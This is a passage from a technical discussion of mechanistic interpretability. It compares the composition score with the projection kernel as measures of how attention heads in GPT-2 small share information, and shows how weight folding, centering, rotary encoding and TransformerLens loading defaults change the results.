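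The square in PK affects how plots of the two scores compare. Yamagiwa and colleagues report that PK values in GPT-2 small spread over more of their possible range, while most composition scores lie close to 0 and vary little. Part of this difference comes from the formulas. When they compared the same type of weights in two heads (queries with queries, keys with keys and so on), the averages were 7.65 for PK and 0.05 for the composition score. A PK of 7.65 corresponds to √7.65/64, or about 0.04, on the scale of the composition score, so the two averages are much closer than they look. Squaring also turns a twofold difference into a fourfold one. It doesn't change how pairs rank, so rankings are a fairer basis for comparison.

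### The case for ignoring strength

Yamagiwa and colleagues want to measure how much information two heads can share when one writes and the other reads, and they equate this with the overlap of the heads' subspaces. On this view, a composition score exaggerates the connection if it is high because of a few aligned directions. They also found that the singular values of the QK and OV matrices vary greatly between layers and heads. Some heads in early layers have very large singular values in their QK matrices, and some in late layers have them in their OV matrices. These differences affect the composition score only through how evenly a head distributes its strength across directions. Their remaining objection is that rewriting the weights can change the score without changing what the model computes.

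Another argument for PK is that the composition score does not account for the inputs a head's channels receive. A channel of strength 1 carries as much as one of strength 10 if its inputs are ten times as large.

PK doesn't measure the inputs either. Using it to measure signal size assumes that the source head's outputs are equally large in all 64 directions of its write subspace and that the target head reads all its directions with equal strength. If a source has channels of strength 10 and 1, its outputs are equally large only when the weaker channel receives inputs ten times the size, and the weights give no reason to expect inputs to compensate so exactly. PK therefore replaces one untested assumption with another when it is used to estimate how large a signal passes between two heads. It needs no assumption about inputs when the aim is to find out which directions a target head could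 receive at all, and this is the better argument for it.

The original use of PK helps explain why one might ignore strength. In a collection of photographs, the strength of a direction depends on which pictures someone happened to take. If only a few show a face lit from the left, the direction for that lighting is weak, but it is just as much a part of how the face can look. Hamm and Lee mention as an advantage that a subspace can fill in missing pictures. In an attention head, however, training sets the strengths along with the directions, so discarding the strengths may discard something the model learned. Strength is sometimes worth keeping even for data made up of subspaces. *Extended Grassmann Kernels for Subspace-Based Learning* extends PK to scaled subspaces, in which some directions can count more than others.

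### One source head and three readers

A small example shows how far the two scores can diverge. Let $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ be orthogonal directions in the residual stream. A source head writes to $e_1$ with strength 10 and to $e_2$ with strength 1. Each of three possible target heads reads one direction with strength 10 and another with strength 1.

| Target head | Reads with strength 10 | Reads with strength 1 | Norm of the product | Composition score | PK |
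|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | $e_1$ | $e_3$ | 100 | 0.990 | 1 |
| Reader B | $e_2$ | $e_1$ | 14.1 | 0.140 | 2 |
| Reader C | $e_3$ | $e_2$ | 1 | 0.010 | 1 |

All four matrices have Frobenius norm √101, so every composition score is the norm of the product divided by 101. Reader A strongly reads the direction that the source strongly writes, and the product has a single channel of strength 100. Reader B's product has two channels of strength 10, because each strong direction is paired with a weak one. Reader C shares only the source's weak direction and reads it weakly.

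The composition score ranks A far ahead of B because, when inputs are equally large in every direction, A receives a signal seven times as large. PK ranks B ahead because B receives something from everything the source writes, while A receives nothing from the source's output along $e_2$, however large that output is.

Which order is more useful depends on the inputs and the purpose. For B to receive a larger signal than A, the inputs to the source's weak channel would have to be about ten times as large as those to its strong one. A trained model could have such a difference, but checking for it requires running the model. Otherwise, A is the better starting point for finding the head that the source influences most. But if a circuit depends on information that the source writes along $e_2$, A can't be part of that route.

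The two scores can rank the readers differently even when the difference in strength is much less than tenfold. Suppose the strong directions are k times as strong as the weak ones, for the source and all the readers. The norm of the product is k² for reader A and √2·k for reader B, so the composition score ranks A first whenever k exceeds √2, or about 1.4.

Readers A and C are a harder case for PK, which ranks them equally. Each shares exactly one dimension with the source, so both have a PK of 1, although the norms of their products are 100 and 1, respectively. C would receive the larger signal only if the inputs to the source's weak channel were more than a hundred times as large as those to its strong one. PK also doesn't show that A and C receive different information, A along $e_1$ and C along $e_2$. To see this, one has to look at the directions themselves, for example the pairs of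 vectors that attain the principal angles.

Counting all directions equally also makes PK discontinuous. If the source's strength along $e_2$ shrinks from 1 toward 0, reader B's PK stays at 2 and drops to 1 only when the strength reaches exactly zero, while B's composition score falls smoothly from 0.140 to 0.100. Rounding errors leave few singular values at exactly zero, so software needs a threshold below which it treats them as zero. The recipe in Intel's *Computing principal angles between two subspaces* uses such a threshold to decide how many dimensions each subspace has, so PK counts a direction just above the threshold in full and ignores one just below it. In GPT-2 small the weight matrices appear to have full rank, so PK counts all 64 directions of each, including the weakest.

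The weakest directions are also the least certain. Björck and Golub bounded how far small changes in two matrices can move the principal angles between their subspaces, and the bound grows with the ratio of each matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. Suppose random variation in training adds a vector of length 0.1 to each of the source head's output columns, at right angles to the directions the source already uses. The column of strength 10 tilts by about 0.6 degrees and the column of strength 1 by about 6 degrees, while a column of strength 0.1 would tilt by 45 degrees. A 45-degree tilt halves the contribution of a perfectly shared direction, but a 6-degree tilt lowers it by only 0.01, so moderate differences in strength do little harm. PK is thus least reliable for heads with many directions about as weak as the noise in their weights, and such heads can still pass a test for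 full rank.

### Which directions make up the top scores

To see how much difference the weighting makes for real heads, Yamagiwa and colleagues split each score in GPT-2 small into the 4,096 terms of its sum, one for each combination of a source direction and a target direction. For each of the OQ, OK and OV pairings, they took the five pairs of heads with the highest PK and the five with the highest composition score, and sorted the terms by size.

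In most of the top pairs by composition score, a few terms account for most of the squared score. These typically lie within the first 10 to 100 terms, and the rest are nearly negligible. In the top pairs by PK, the terms fall off more gradually. The paper concludes that the composition score strongly reflects a few directions with large singular values, while PK treats all directions alike.

They also report that the terms decline more slowly in four pairs, those ranked third and fourth by composition score for OK and for OV. The target heads of the two OK pairs are L6H9 and L5H11, and the two OV pairs involve the OV matrices of L4H3 and L6H0. All four heads are in the middle layers, where the singular values of QK matrices are more even than in early layers and those of OV matrices are more even than in late layers.

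The contrast may be less sharp than it looks, partly because the two sets of curves describe different pairs of heads. Concentrated heads can reach higher composition scores, so picking the top pairs by that score tends to select them. Plotting both sets of terms for the same pairs would separate the effect of the weighting from that of this selection.

The total PK doesn't depend on the choice of basis, but the way it divides into terms does. The terms here come from using the singular vectors of the weight matrices as bases, which is the natural choice for a comparison with the composition score. If the bases are instead the vectors that attain the principal angles, the matrix of dot products is diagonal, and at most 64 of the 4,096 terms are nonzero. The gradual decline in the terms therefore doesn't prove that a high PK comes from many shared directions. The 64 principal angles would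 show whether it comes from a few very close directions or from many moderately close ones.

A composition score concentrated in a few terms may be appropriate if heads communicate through the same few directions. Yamagiwa and colleagues themselves cite Merullo and colleagues' finding that the score between certain heads in the IOI circuit, such as S-inhibition and name mover heads, can be high even with only a small number of singular vectors. But the score favors the strongest directions, which need not be the ones a circuit uses.

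The concentration may also explain why the top pairs under the two scores are in different layers. Yamagiwa and colleagues diagrammed the 20 highest-scoring pairs for each of OQ, OK and OV. The composition score diagram contained many early-layer heads and many links between distant layers, including high OV scores from layer 1 to layer 11. The PK diagram contained more of the late-layer heads related to name movers. The OQ and OK scores use the target head's QK matrix, and the OV score uses its OV matrix. Since QK matrices are more concentrated in early layers and OV matrices in late ones, the composition score can reach higher values for early targets in OQ and OK and for late targets in OV. This would produce at least part of the pattern even if the subspaces overlapped equally everywhere.

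### How far the rankings agree

Over all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, the two scores largely agree. Yamagiwa and colleagues computed Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores rank all pairs in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. They also computed it for only the pairs in the top 3 percent of either score.

| Pairing | All pairs | Pairs in the top 3 percent of either score |
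|---|---|---|
| OQ | 0.885 | −0.251 |
| OK | 0.844 | −0.109 |
| OV | 0.866 | 0.186 |

The paper interprets the drop as a sign that PK and the composition score behave differently among high-scoring pairs. These pairs matter most in practice because interpretability researchers usually look only at the top of the list.

However, selecting pairs this way would lower the correlation by itself. A pair with a modest PK or a modest composition score can enter the selection only if its other score is very high. This excludes pairs that are modest on both scores, which contribute much of the overall agreement. The remaining pairs include some with a high composition score and a lower PK, and others with the reverse, and these two groups push the correlation toward negative values. The same thing would happen with two noisy measurements of a single quantity.

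To estimate the rough size of this effect, suppose the two scores followed a joint normal distribution with the same rank correlations over all pairs as in GPT-2 small. Keeping only pairs in the top 3 percent of either score would then reduce the rank correlation to roughly 0.2 for OQ and 0.1 for OK and OV. Selection alone could therefore explain the entire drop for OV and most of the drop for OK. The observed correlation of −0.251 for OQ is well below the model's prediction, so OQ provides the best evidence of the three pairings that the scores disagree more at the top than elsewhere. This evidence is still tentative, because the scores of trained heads may not follow a joint normal distribution.

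Yamagiwa and colleagues also observe that many of the pairs in the top 3 percent only by composition score have a small PK, which is more informative than the correlations. The selection does not guarantee a small PK, because it only requires a PK below the top 3 percent. Like the source head and reader A, these pairs have a few strong directions that align closely, while the rest of their subspaces overlap little.

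## How the scores change with the way the weights are written

Many different sets of weights define the same model. For example, doubling a head's value weights and halving its output weights changes the stored numbers but none of the model's output probabilities. A score that changes under such a rewriting depends partly on which of the equivalent sets of weights is used. Yamagiwa and colleagues raise this objection to the composition score. The objection is correct for some rewritings, but in its general form it also applies to the projection kernel.

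### Row vectors and column vectors

The formulas so far treat a residual stream vector as a column and put the weight matrix on its left. Many programs store each token's vector as a row and put the matrix on its right. This transposes every weight matrix and reverses the order of every product. Making both changes throughout leaves the model and every score the same, because a matrix and its transpose have the same norm and singular values.

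Translating formulas only partly between the column and row conventions causes trouble. TransformerLens, a Python library that many interpretability researchers use, writes vectors as rows. Its documentation page *transformer_lens.components* explains that the library multiplies the value weights by the output weights, in that order, while Elhage and colleagues put the output weights first. The library's OV matrix is therefore the transpose of theirs. The QK matrix is the same in both conventions. With row vectors, the logit is $x_i \tilde W_Q \tilde W_K^\top x_j^\top$, where a tilde marks the library's version of a matrix. Since $\tilde W_Q=W_Q^\top$ and $\tilde W_K=W_K^\top$, the matrix in the middle is still $W_Q^\top W_K$.

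| Kind of composition | Product with columns | Product with rows |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | $W_{QK}'^{\top}W_{OV}$ | $\tilde W_{OV}W'_{QK}$ |
| K-composition | $W'_{QK}W_{OV}$ | $\tilde W_{OV}W_{QK}'^{\top}$ |
| V-composition | $W'_{OV}W_{OV}$ | $\tilde W_{OV}\tilde W'_{OV}$ |

With column vectors, the QK matrix needs a transpose for Q-composition, and with row vectors it needs one for K-composition. A programmer who reverses the order of the product but doesn't move the transpose swaps the two scores. Another mistake is to copy $W'_{QK}W_{OV}$ unchanged and insert the library's OV matrix. This compares the target head's key weights with the source head's value weights, so it measures overlap with what the source head reads instead of what it writes.

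All these matrices are 768 by 768, so a program that transposes one by mistake still runs and returns plausible numbers between 0 and 1. PK is safer in this respect because it starts from 768-by-64 matrices, and transposing just one of them usually makes the sizes incompatible.

A toy case can be used to find two mistakes in the code. Suppose the source head reads $e_3$ and writes $e_1$, while the target head's query reads only $e_1$ and its key reads only $e_2$. The OQ score should be 1 and the OK score 0. Swapped scores mean a transpose is misplaced, and two zeros mean the code is using the source head's read direction instead of its write direction.

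### A change of basis inside a head

A head's queries and keys affect the model only through their dot products, so the 64 numbers in each have no fixed meaning. Let B be any invertible 64-by-64 matrix. Replacing $W_Q$ with $BW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $B^{-\top}W_K$ leaves the QK matrix as it was, and a similar replacement works for the values and outputs:

$$(BW_Q)^\top(B^{-\top}W_K)=W_Q^\top W_K,\qquad (W_OB^{-1})(BW_V)=W_OW_V .$$

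The model computes the same function as long as the bias vectors that GPT-2 small adds to queries, keys and values undergo the same change. Heads that share key and value weights must also share $B$. The composition score can't change, because it uses only the QK and OV matrices. PK can't change either, because the rows of $BW_Q$ span the same subspace as the rows of $W_Q$.

This rewriting does affect Simple-CS, a variant that Yamagiwa and colleagues include as a baseline. Simple-CS applies the composition score's ratio to single weight matrices instead of the QK and OV matrices. For the OQ pairing it is

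$$\text{Simple-CS}=\frac{\lVert W'_QW_O\rVert_F}{\lVert W'_Q\rVert_F\,\lVert W_O\rVert_F},$$

with $W'_K$ or $W'_V$ in place of $W'_Q$ for OK and OV. Like PK, it ignores the source head's value weights and, for OQ, the target head's key weights. However, the strengths of the channels in $W_O$ alone depend on how the head's total strength happens to be split between $W_O$ and $W_V$.

Suppose the source head's $W_O$ has columns $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the target head's $W_Q$ has rows $e_1$ and $e_3$. The product $W_Q W_O$ has norm 1 and each factor has norm √2, so Simple-CS is 0.5. Multiplying the first column of $W_O$ by 10 and dividing the first row of $W_V$ by 10 leaves the source head's output unchanged but raises Simple-CS to 0.70. The opposite rescaling lowers it to 0.07, while PK is 1 in all three cases.

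Some choices of B give Simple-CS a clear meaning. If B makes the columns of $W_O$ orthonormal, and a similar change makes the rows of the target head's $W_Q$ orthonormal, then Simple-CS equals √PK/64 and ranks pairs exactly as PK does. Another choice splits each channel's strength evenly, so that both factors of the OV matrix get the square root of every singular value. Simple-CS then becomes

$$\text{Simple-CS}^2=\sum_{i,j}\frac{\tau_i}{\sum_k\tau_k}\,\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_k\sigma_k}\cos^2\theta_{ij},$$

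where $\tau_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are again the strengths of the QK and OV matrices. The weights here are the strengths themselves, not their squares, so an evenly split Simple-CS is a compromise between the composition score and PK.

Trained weights may already be close to an even split, because training often penalizes large weights, and for a fixed product the sum of the two factors' squared norms is smallest when the split is even. Simple-CS would then be less arbitrary in practice than in theory, but one would have to check the split for each model. Rewriting all heads with an even split before computing the score makes this check unnecessary.

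### Rotating the residual stream

Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. Rotating all the matrices that read from or write to the stream rotates it without changing the model's behavior. A rotation $G$ changes every write matrix $W_O$ to $GW_O$ and every read matrix $W_Q$ to $W_QG^{-1}$. The token and position vectors rotate too, and the matrix that computes the final output probabilities changes in the same way as a read matrix.

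None of the three scores changes. For CS, the product of the target and source matrices becomes $GTSG^{-1}$, which has the same Frobenius norm as $TS$ because $G$ is a rotation. For PK, both subspaces rotate together, so the angles between them don't change. Yamagiwa and colleagues prove this for PK and use it to simplify their calculation of the scores expected between random subspaces. For Simple-CS, the product $W'_QG^{-1}GW_O$ equals $W'_QW_O$, and neither factor's norm changes.

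Elhage and colleagues leave layer normalization out of this argument. In GPT-2 small, layer normalization subtracts the mean of the 768 coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, so it treats the coordinates differently. A rotation therefore preserves the model's function only if the gains are first folded into the weights and the rotation leaves the direction (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged.

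### Stretching the residual stream

In a model without layer normalization, any invertible G preserves the function, not just a rotation, because a read matrix times a write matrix becomes $W'_QG^{-1}GW_O=W'_QW_O$. But a general G changes lengths and angles, which all three scores depend on.

In two dimensions, let the source head write along (1, 0) and the target head read along (1, 1)/√2. The angle is 45 degrees and PK is 0.5. Now express the second coordinate of the stream in a unit a tenth the size, so that all its values become ten times as large. Write weights to that coordinate grow tenfold, and read weights from it shrink to a tenth, so the read weights are multiplied by diag(1, 0.1). The write direction is still (1, 0), and the read direction becomes proportional to (1, 0.1). PK is now

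$$\frac{1^2}{1^2+0.1^2}=\frac{1}{1.01}\approx 0.990 .$$

Each head has only one channel here, so the composition score and Simple-CS both equal √PK and rise from 0.707 to 0.995. If the second coordinate shrinks to a tenth instead, PK falls to 1/101, or about 0.01. The target head receives the same signal in all three cases.

The tenfold stretch can lower PK even when two heads match perfectly. If both heads use the direction (1, 1)/√2, PK is 1. After the stretch, the source writes along (1, 10) and the target reads along (1, 0.1), so PK falls to 4/102.01, or about 0.04.

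Yamagiwa and colleagues present this lack of invariance as a limitation of the composition score. They point out that inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two matrices of the product leaves the product unchanged but changes the norms in the denominator. The insertion also changes the write and read subspaces, so the objection applies equally to PK. Both scores are invariant when the inserted matrix is a rotation, but not in general.

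Only a score of exactly zero is unchanged by every stretch, because it means that the product itself is zero. The axioms in the forum post *formalizing composition* are also unaffected, since they concern only what the target maps to zero, but they help little in telling trained heads apart. Measuring how closely two heads align requires a way to measure angles.

Layer normalization limits which changes of basis preserve the model's function. After subtracting the mean, it divides the vector by its standard deviation, which is proportional to its length. Stretching one coordinate would change this divisor by an amount that depends on the input, and no fixed change to the weights could compensate. Apart from changes along the all-ones direction, the only changes of basis that preserve the function in GPT-2 small are therefore rotations and uniform scalings, and none of the three scores changes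 under these. The objection is thus strongest for models without normalization. In GPT-2 small, the angles between directions in the stream are meaningful, provided both heads' directions are expressed in the same coordinates.

### Folding the gains into the read weights

The stored weights of GPT-2 small don't use the same coordinates for reading and writing. A head's output weights write straight to the stream, but its query, key and value weights act on the stream after layer normalization has applied the gains. With gains $\gamma$ and biases $\beta$, layer normalization computes $D\hat x+\beta$, where D is the diagonal matrix of gains and $\hat x$ is the stream vector after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The query is then

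$$W_Q(D\hat x+\beta)+b_Q=(W_QD)\,\hat x+(W_Q\beta+b_Q).$$

Folding replaces $W_Q$ with $W_QD$, adjusts the bias, and drops the gains and biases from layer normalization. It works the same way for keys and values and preserves the function exactly.

Folding can change all three scores because multiplying the read weights by D rescales their coordinates, as a stretch does. With gains of 1 and 0.1, a read direction (1, 1)/√2 becomes proportional to (1, 0.1), and its PK with the write direction (1, 0) again rises from 0.5 to 0.990. A stretch of the whole stream also makes the opposite change to the write weights, but folding does not change them, so the product $W'_QW_O$ becomes $W'_QDW_O$. The model uses the folded product because the source head's output passes through the gains on its way to the query, so a score computed from unfolded weights leaves out this step.

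Gains usually turn a direction far less than the two-dimensional example suggests, and equal gains do not turn it at all. Suppose all 768 entries of a read direction have equal size, and the standard deviation of the gains is 30 percent of their mean. The cosine between the direction before and after folding is the mean gain divided by the root-mean-square gain, or 1/√1.09. That is a turn of about 17 degrees, which would lower a squared cosine of 1 to 0.92.

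The composition score can also change when the subspaces stay the same. Suppose a target head reads $e_1$ with strength 10 and $e_2$ with strength 1, and the source head writes only $e_2$. The composition score is 1/√101, or about 0.10. Now suppose the gains are 0.1 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second. Folding them into this side of the QK matrix makes both strengths 1, which raises the score to 0.71 but leaves PK at 1.

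Folding also changes three of the matrices used to compute the composition score for OQ, but only one, the target head's $W_Q$, for PK and Simple-CS.

### Removing the all-ones direction

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, which removes its component along the direction $n=(1,1,\dots,1)/\sqrt{768}$. Anything a head writes along $n$ is therefore removed before another head can read it. Centering the write weights removes this component from the weights themselves by replacing $W_O$ with $HW_O$, where $H=I-nn^\top$. This doesn't change the model's output, because GPT-2 small applies layer normalization before every read from the residual stream.

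Centering can change PK by at most 1. The directions in the write subspace at right angles to n form a subspace that centering leaves alone. It has 63 dimensions, unless the whole write subspace is at right angles to n, in which case nothing changes at all. The remaining dimension runs along some unit vector a before centering and along another, b, afterwards. If P′ is the projection onto the read subspace, the change in PK is

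$$\mathrm{PK}_{\text{after}}-\mathrm{PK}_{\text{before}}=\lVert P'b\rVert^2-\lVert P'a\rVert^2 .$$

Both terms lie between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between -1 and 1. For a read subspace unrelated to these vectors, each term averages about 64/768, or 0.08. If a is n itself, centering leaves no b, and the write subspace loses a dimension. Software that still returns 64 basis vectors then fills the last one with rounding error, so it is worth checking the rank.

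The composition score has no comparable protection. Suppose a source head writes along n with strength 10 and along an orthogonal direction e with strength 1, while the target head reads only e. The composition score is 1/√101, or about 0.10. Centering removes the component along n, which the target does not read, and the score rises to 1. More generally, if the target's read weights already have no component along n, centering divides the composition score by √(1 − s), where s is the share of the source matrix's squared norm along n. A share of one half raises the score by 41 percent, and a share of 99 percent raises it tenfold. The same holds for Simple-CS, with s computed from $W_O$ alone.

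Folding usually also deletes the component along n from the read weights $W_QD$, which gives $W_QDH$. This is possible because $\hat x$ has no component along n. If the read weights kept that component, all three scores could count overlap along n that carries no signal.

Centering is only valid for layer normalization in its original form. Recent language models often use RMS normalization instead, which divides by the root-mean-square of the coordinates without subtracting the mean. In those models the all-ones direction carries information like any other, so deleting it changes what the model computes. Gains can still be folded into the read weights.

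### Rotary position encoding

GPT-2 small adds position vectors to the residual stream, so each head has a single QK matrix. Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. According to an update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, this makes the linear map from the residual stream depend on position.

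The 64 coordinates of a query form 32 pairs, and the encoding rotates each pair at its own speed as the position increases. In the dot product of a query at position i and a key at position j, only the difference between the two rotations remains:

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top\,\Phi_{i-j}\,W_K\,x_j ,$$

where $\Phi_{i-j}$ is a 64-by-64 rotation that depends on the distance i − j. The head therefore has one QK matrix for each distance, and each can give a different OQ and OK composition score. The plain product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the QK matrix for distance zero, when a token attends to itself.

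The effect can be large. For example, a head with a single pair of coordinates might have query weights that read $e_1$ and $e_2$ with strength 1, and key weights with strengths 10 and 1. At distance zero, the QK matrix links $e_1$ to the strong key direction, so a source head that writes $e_1$ has an OQ composition score of 0.995. The score falls to 0.10 at a distance where the rotation reaches 90 degrees, because the QK matrix then links $e_1$ to the weak key direction.

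PK doesn't depend on the distance, because rotating the 64 query coordinates leaves the subspace that $W_Q$ reads unchanged. Simple-CS doesn't either, since the rotation preserves the norms of $W'_Q$ and $W'_QW_O$. Rotary encoding doesn't change the values, so it doesn't affect any OV scores.

For the composition score, one can pick a distance that suits the circuit, such as 1 for a head that attends to the previous token, or take an average. If every angle is equally likely in every pair, the average squared norm of the OQ product has a simple form,

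$$\sum_{p=1}^{32}\tfrac12\,\lVert W'_{K,p}\rVert_F^2\;\lVert W'_{Q,p}W_{OV}\rVert_F^2,$$

where $W'_{K,p}$ and $W'_{Q,p}$ are the two rows of the target head's key and query weights for pair p. Leaving out $W_{OV}$ gives the average for the target matrix in the denominator. The assumption is poor for pairs that rotate slowly, because they may cover only a small range of angles within the longest text a model accepts.

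Rotary encoding also restricts the change of basis B for a head's queries and keys, because B must commute with all the rotations $\Phi$. If the pairs rotate at different speeds, B can only scale and rotate each pair separately. The query and key strengths are therefore less arbitrary than in GPT-2 small, but Simple-CS still depends on how each head splits its strength between values and outputs.

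### The effect on GPT-2 small

Yamagiwa and colleagues measured how much folding and centering matter. They computed PK and the composition score from the original weights of GPT-2 small, and again after folding and centering the read weights and centering the write weights. For each pairing, they compared the 20 highest-scoring links between heads.

| Pairing | Top 20 links shared, PK | Top 20 links shared, composition score |
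|---|---|---|
| OQ | 19 | 1 |
| OK | 20 | 4 |
| OV | 18 | 11 |
| Total of 60 | 57 | 16 |

Preprocessing the weights hardly changed the PK diagram, but it changed the composition score diagram almost completely. Links between distant layers, which had appeared only for OV, now appeared for OQ and OK too. Many pairs of heads also had links in both OQ and OK, which Yamagiwa and colleagues interpret as a sign that preprocessing makes the query and key weights more similar, as measured by the score.

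A top-20 list can change a lot when many scores are nearly tied, so comparing the scores of all pairs is a useful check. This comparison covered 10,296 pairs of heads, including pairs in the same layer, and all 16 combinations of query, key, value and output weights. For PK, the Pearson correlation between original and preprocessed scores was close to 1 for every combination, with a mean of 0.989. For the composition score, the correlation was lower for combinations that involved query or key weights, with a minimum of 0.546 for source keys paired with target outputs. Information doesn't flow between those weights, but the top-20 lists also changed a lot for OQ and OK.

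When PK was divided by 64 so that both scores ran from 0 to 1, its mean squared error was smaller than or similar to the composition score's in all 16 combinations. This probably understates PK's advantage, because the composition score corresponds to (√PK)/64, not PK/64. Near a typical PK of 7.65, a small change in PK changes PK/64 about 5.5 times as much as it changes (√PK)/64, which makes the squared error about 30 times as large.

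For both scores, the error was larger when a combination involved only query and key weights than when it involved only value and output weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues don't explain this difference, but they note that queries, keys and values all go through the same folding. For the composition score, part of the reason may be that a QK matrix contains two folded factors and an OV matrix contains only one. This would also fit the top-20 lists, where OV kept more links than OQ or OK. This explanation can't account for the pattern in PK, which uses one weight matrix from each head for every combination.

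The changes also varied across layers. After preprocessing, the composition scores between two heads' query weights, and between their key weights, increased in layers 1 and 2. But for weights of the same type, the overall average PK only rose from 7.65 to 7.71 and the average composition score stayed at 0.05, so an average is a poor test of whether preprocessing matters.

Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest that PK's stability may mean it captures intrinsic properties of the heads. Stability alone is weak evidence for this, since a score that gave every pair the same value would be perfectly stable. The experiment does show that someone computing PK for GPT-2 small needn't worry much about which version of the weights they have. The choice matters a great deal for the composition score, and the folded weights are the better option because the unfolded ones leave out gains that the model applies.

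This also affects the comparison between the two scores. Yamagiwa and colleagues use the original weights for their main results, including the diagrams and rank correlations in the previous section. They therefore compare PK with a version of the composition score that omits the gains and counts output along the all-ones direction. Repeating the comparison on preprocessed weights would be fairer to the composition score. Adding Simple-CS would help explain the instability, because it weights directions by strength but uses only one folded matrix for each of OQ, OK and OV.

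### Defaults in TransformerLens

Researchers can switch between the two versions of the weights without noticing. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, the library's older way of loading a model folds layer normalization and centers the write weights by default. It also centers the matrix that produces the output logits and moves the value biases into the output bias, but neither step affects the three scores. An option that makes the two factors of the QK and OV matrices "even" could change Simple-CS but not the other two scores, and it is off by default. A separate loading function turns all these steps off.

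The defaults have since changed. Yamagiwa and colleagues report that version 2.16.1, from June 2025, still preprocessed weights on loading. Version 3.0.0, from April 2026, introduced a replacement class that keeps the original weights unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, and version 4.0.0 removed the older class in September 2026. A researcher who moves a script to the new class without calling this function will get different composition scores for the same model.

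The older class has a function, `all_composition_scores`, that takes "Q", "K" or "V" as its mode and returns a composition score for every pair of heads, arranged by the layer and head number of each. The documentation refers to the three ratios of Elhage and colleagues for the definition, but doesn't specify whether the function subtracts the value expected for random matrices, as they did by default. The function uses whatever weights the model holds, so its results depend on the loading options.

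### Which version to use and what to report

All three scores are best computed after folding the gains into the query, key and value weights, so that read and write directions use the same coordinates and the products match what the model computes. In models with ordinary layer normalization, the read and write weights should also be centered, because the all-ones direction carries no information between heads. In models with RMS normalization, the gains should still be folded in, but the weights should not be centered. Simple-CS also requires splitting each head's strengths evenly between its two factors.

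A published score should come with enough detail for someone else to reproduce it:

- the model, the library version and the loading options, including whether the weights are folded and centered
- the matrix product for each pairing, with its transposes and whether vectors are rows or columns
- for the composition score in models with rotary encoding, the distance or the range of distances
- for PK, the rank of each subspace and the threshold that determined it
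- any baseline subtracted from the score

It is also worth computing the scores from the original weights and reporting how many of the top pairs stay the same. A pair that appears in only one list isn't necessarily wrong, but readers should know that its position depends on the gains or the all-ones direction.

| Rewriting or change | Preserves the model's function? | Composition score | PK | Simple-CS |
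|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows instead of columns, fully translated | Yes | Same | Same | Same |
| Change of basis inside a head | Yes, but rotary encoding restricts it for queries and keys | Same | Same | Changes |
| Rotation of the residual stream | Yes, but with layer normalization only after folding and if the all-ones direction stays fixed | Same | Same | Same |
| General invertible change of the stream's basis | Only without normalization | Changes | Changes | Changes |
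| Folding gains into read weights | Yes | Changes | Changes, but little in GPT-2 small | Changes |
| Centering write weights | Yes with layer normalization, no with RMS normalization | Can change greatly | Changes by at most 1 | Can change greatly |
| Different token distance under rotary encoding | Not a rewriting, since the model uses every distance | Changes for OQ and OK | Same | Same |

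## Scoring layers, feed-forward blocks and heads that share weights

PK can't measure how strongly a whole layer or feed-forward block feeds a later head in GPT-2 small, because it gives every such pair the same value. The composition score does vary between pairs, but only because layers and blocks write more strongly in some directions than in others.

### Why PK is constant for a whole layer

Each of the 12 heads in a layer writes to 64 dimensions, and 12 × 64 = 768 is exactly the size of the residual stream. Placing the 12 output matrices side by side gives a 768-by-768 matrix. Unless its columns happen to be linearly dependent, they span the whole stream. The projection P onto the layer's write subspace is then the identity matrix, so for any later head with read projection P′,

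$$\mathrm{PK}=\operatorname{tr}(PP')=\operatorname{tr}(P')=64 .$$

Between two whole layers of GPT-2 small, PK is always 768, the highest possible value, regardless of the weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues note the same limit for random subspaces: when both fill the d-dimensional space, PK equals d and its variance is zero. The same problem arises in the two other models they study, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, because their head dimensions also add up to the full stream (16 × 64 = 1,024 and 14 × 64 = 896).

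They checked the rank of each head's matrices but not of a whole layer's, so the full span is an assumption. A small shortfall would have little effect on PK, because each missing dimension can lower it by at most 1. If the 12 heads spanned only 760 dimensions, PK with any later head would still be at least 56.

To compute a composition score for a layer, one can place its 12 OV matrices $S_1,\dots,S_{12}$ side by side. The squared norm of the product is then the sum of the squared norms for the separate heads, which gives

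$$\mathrm{CS}(T,S)^2=\sum_{h}\frac{\lVert S_h\rVert_F^2}{\sum_k\lVert S_k\rVert_F^2}\;\mathrm{CS}(T,S_h)^2 .$$

The layer's squared score is a weighted average of its heads' squared scores. The only new information is in the weights, which restore the differences in norm between heads that the separate scores remove. (Adding the OV matrices together instead would assume that all 12 heads attend to the same token, and it would let opposite outputs cancel.)

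Take a two-dimensional stream and a layer with two heads. The first head writes $e_1$ with strength 10, and the second writes $e_2$ with strength 1. Target A reads only $e_1$, and target B reads only $e_2$.

| Source | PK with A | PK with B | Composition score with A | Composition score with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First head | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second head | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Whole layer | 1 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.100 |

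PK differs between the targets for either head but not for the layer. The layer's composition score does differ between them, but only because of the tenfold difference in strength. With equal strengths, the layer would score 1/√2, or 0.71, with both targets. The corresponding value in GPT-2 small is 1/√768, or about 0.036. A layer scores higher than this with a target that favors the layer's stronger directions, and lower with one that favors its weaker directions.

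### Subspaces of unequal dimension

Comparing a head with a larger or smaller unit requires a version of PK for subspaces of different sizes. If the source's write subspace has m dimensions and the target's read subspace has n, there are as many principal angles as the smaller of the two numbers. PK is still the sum of their squared cosines, and the formulas $\lVert U^\top U'\rVert_F^2$ and $\operatorname{tr}(PP')$ still hold. Its limits are

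$$\max(0,\;m+n-d)\;\le\;\mathrm{PK}\;\le\;\min(m,n).$$

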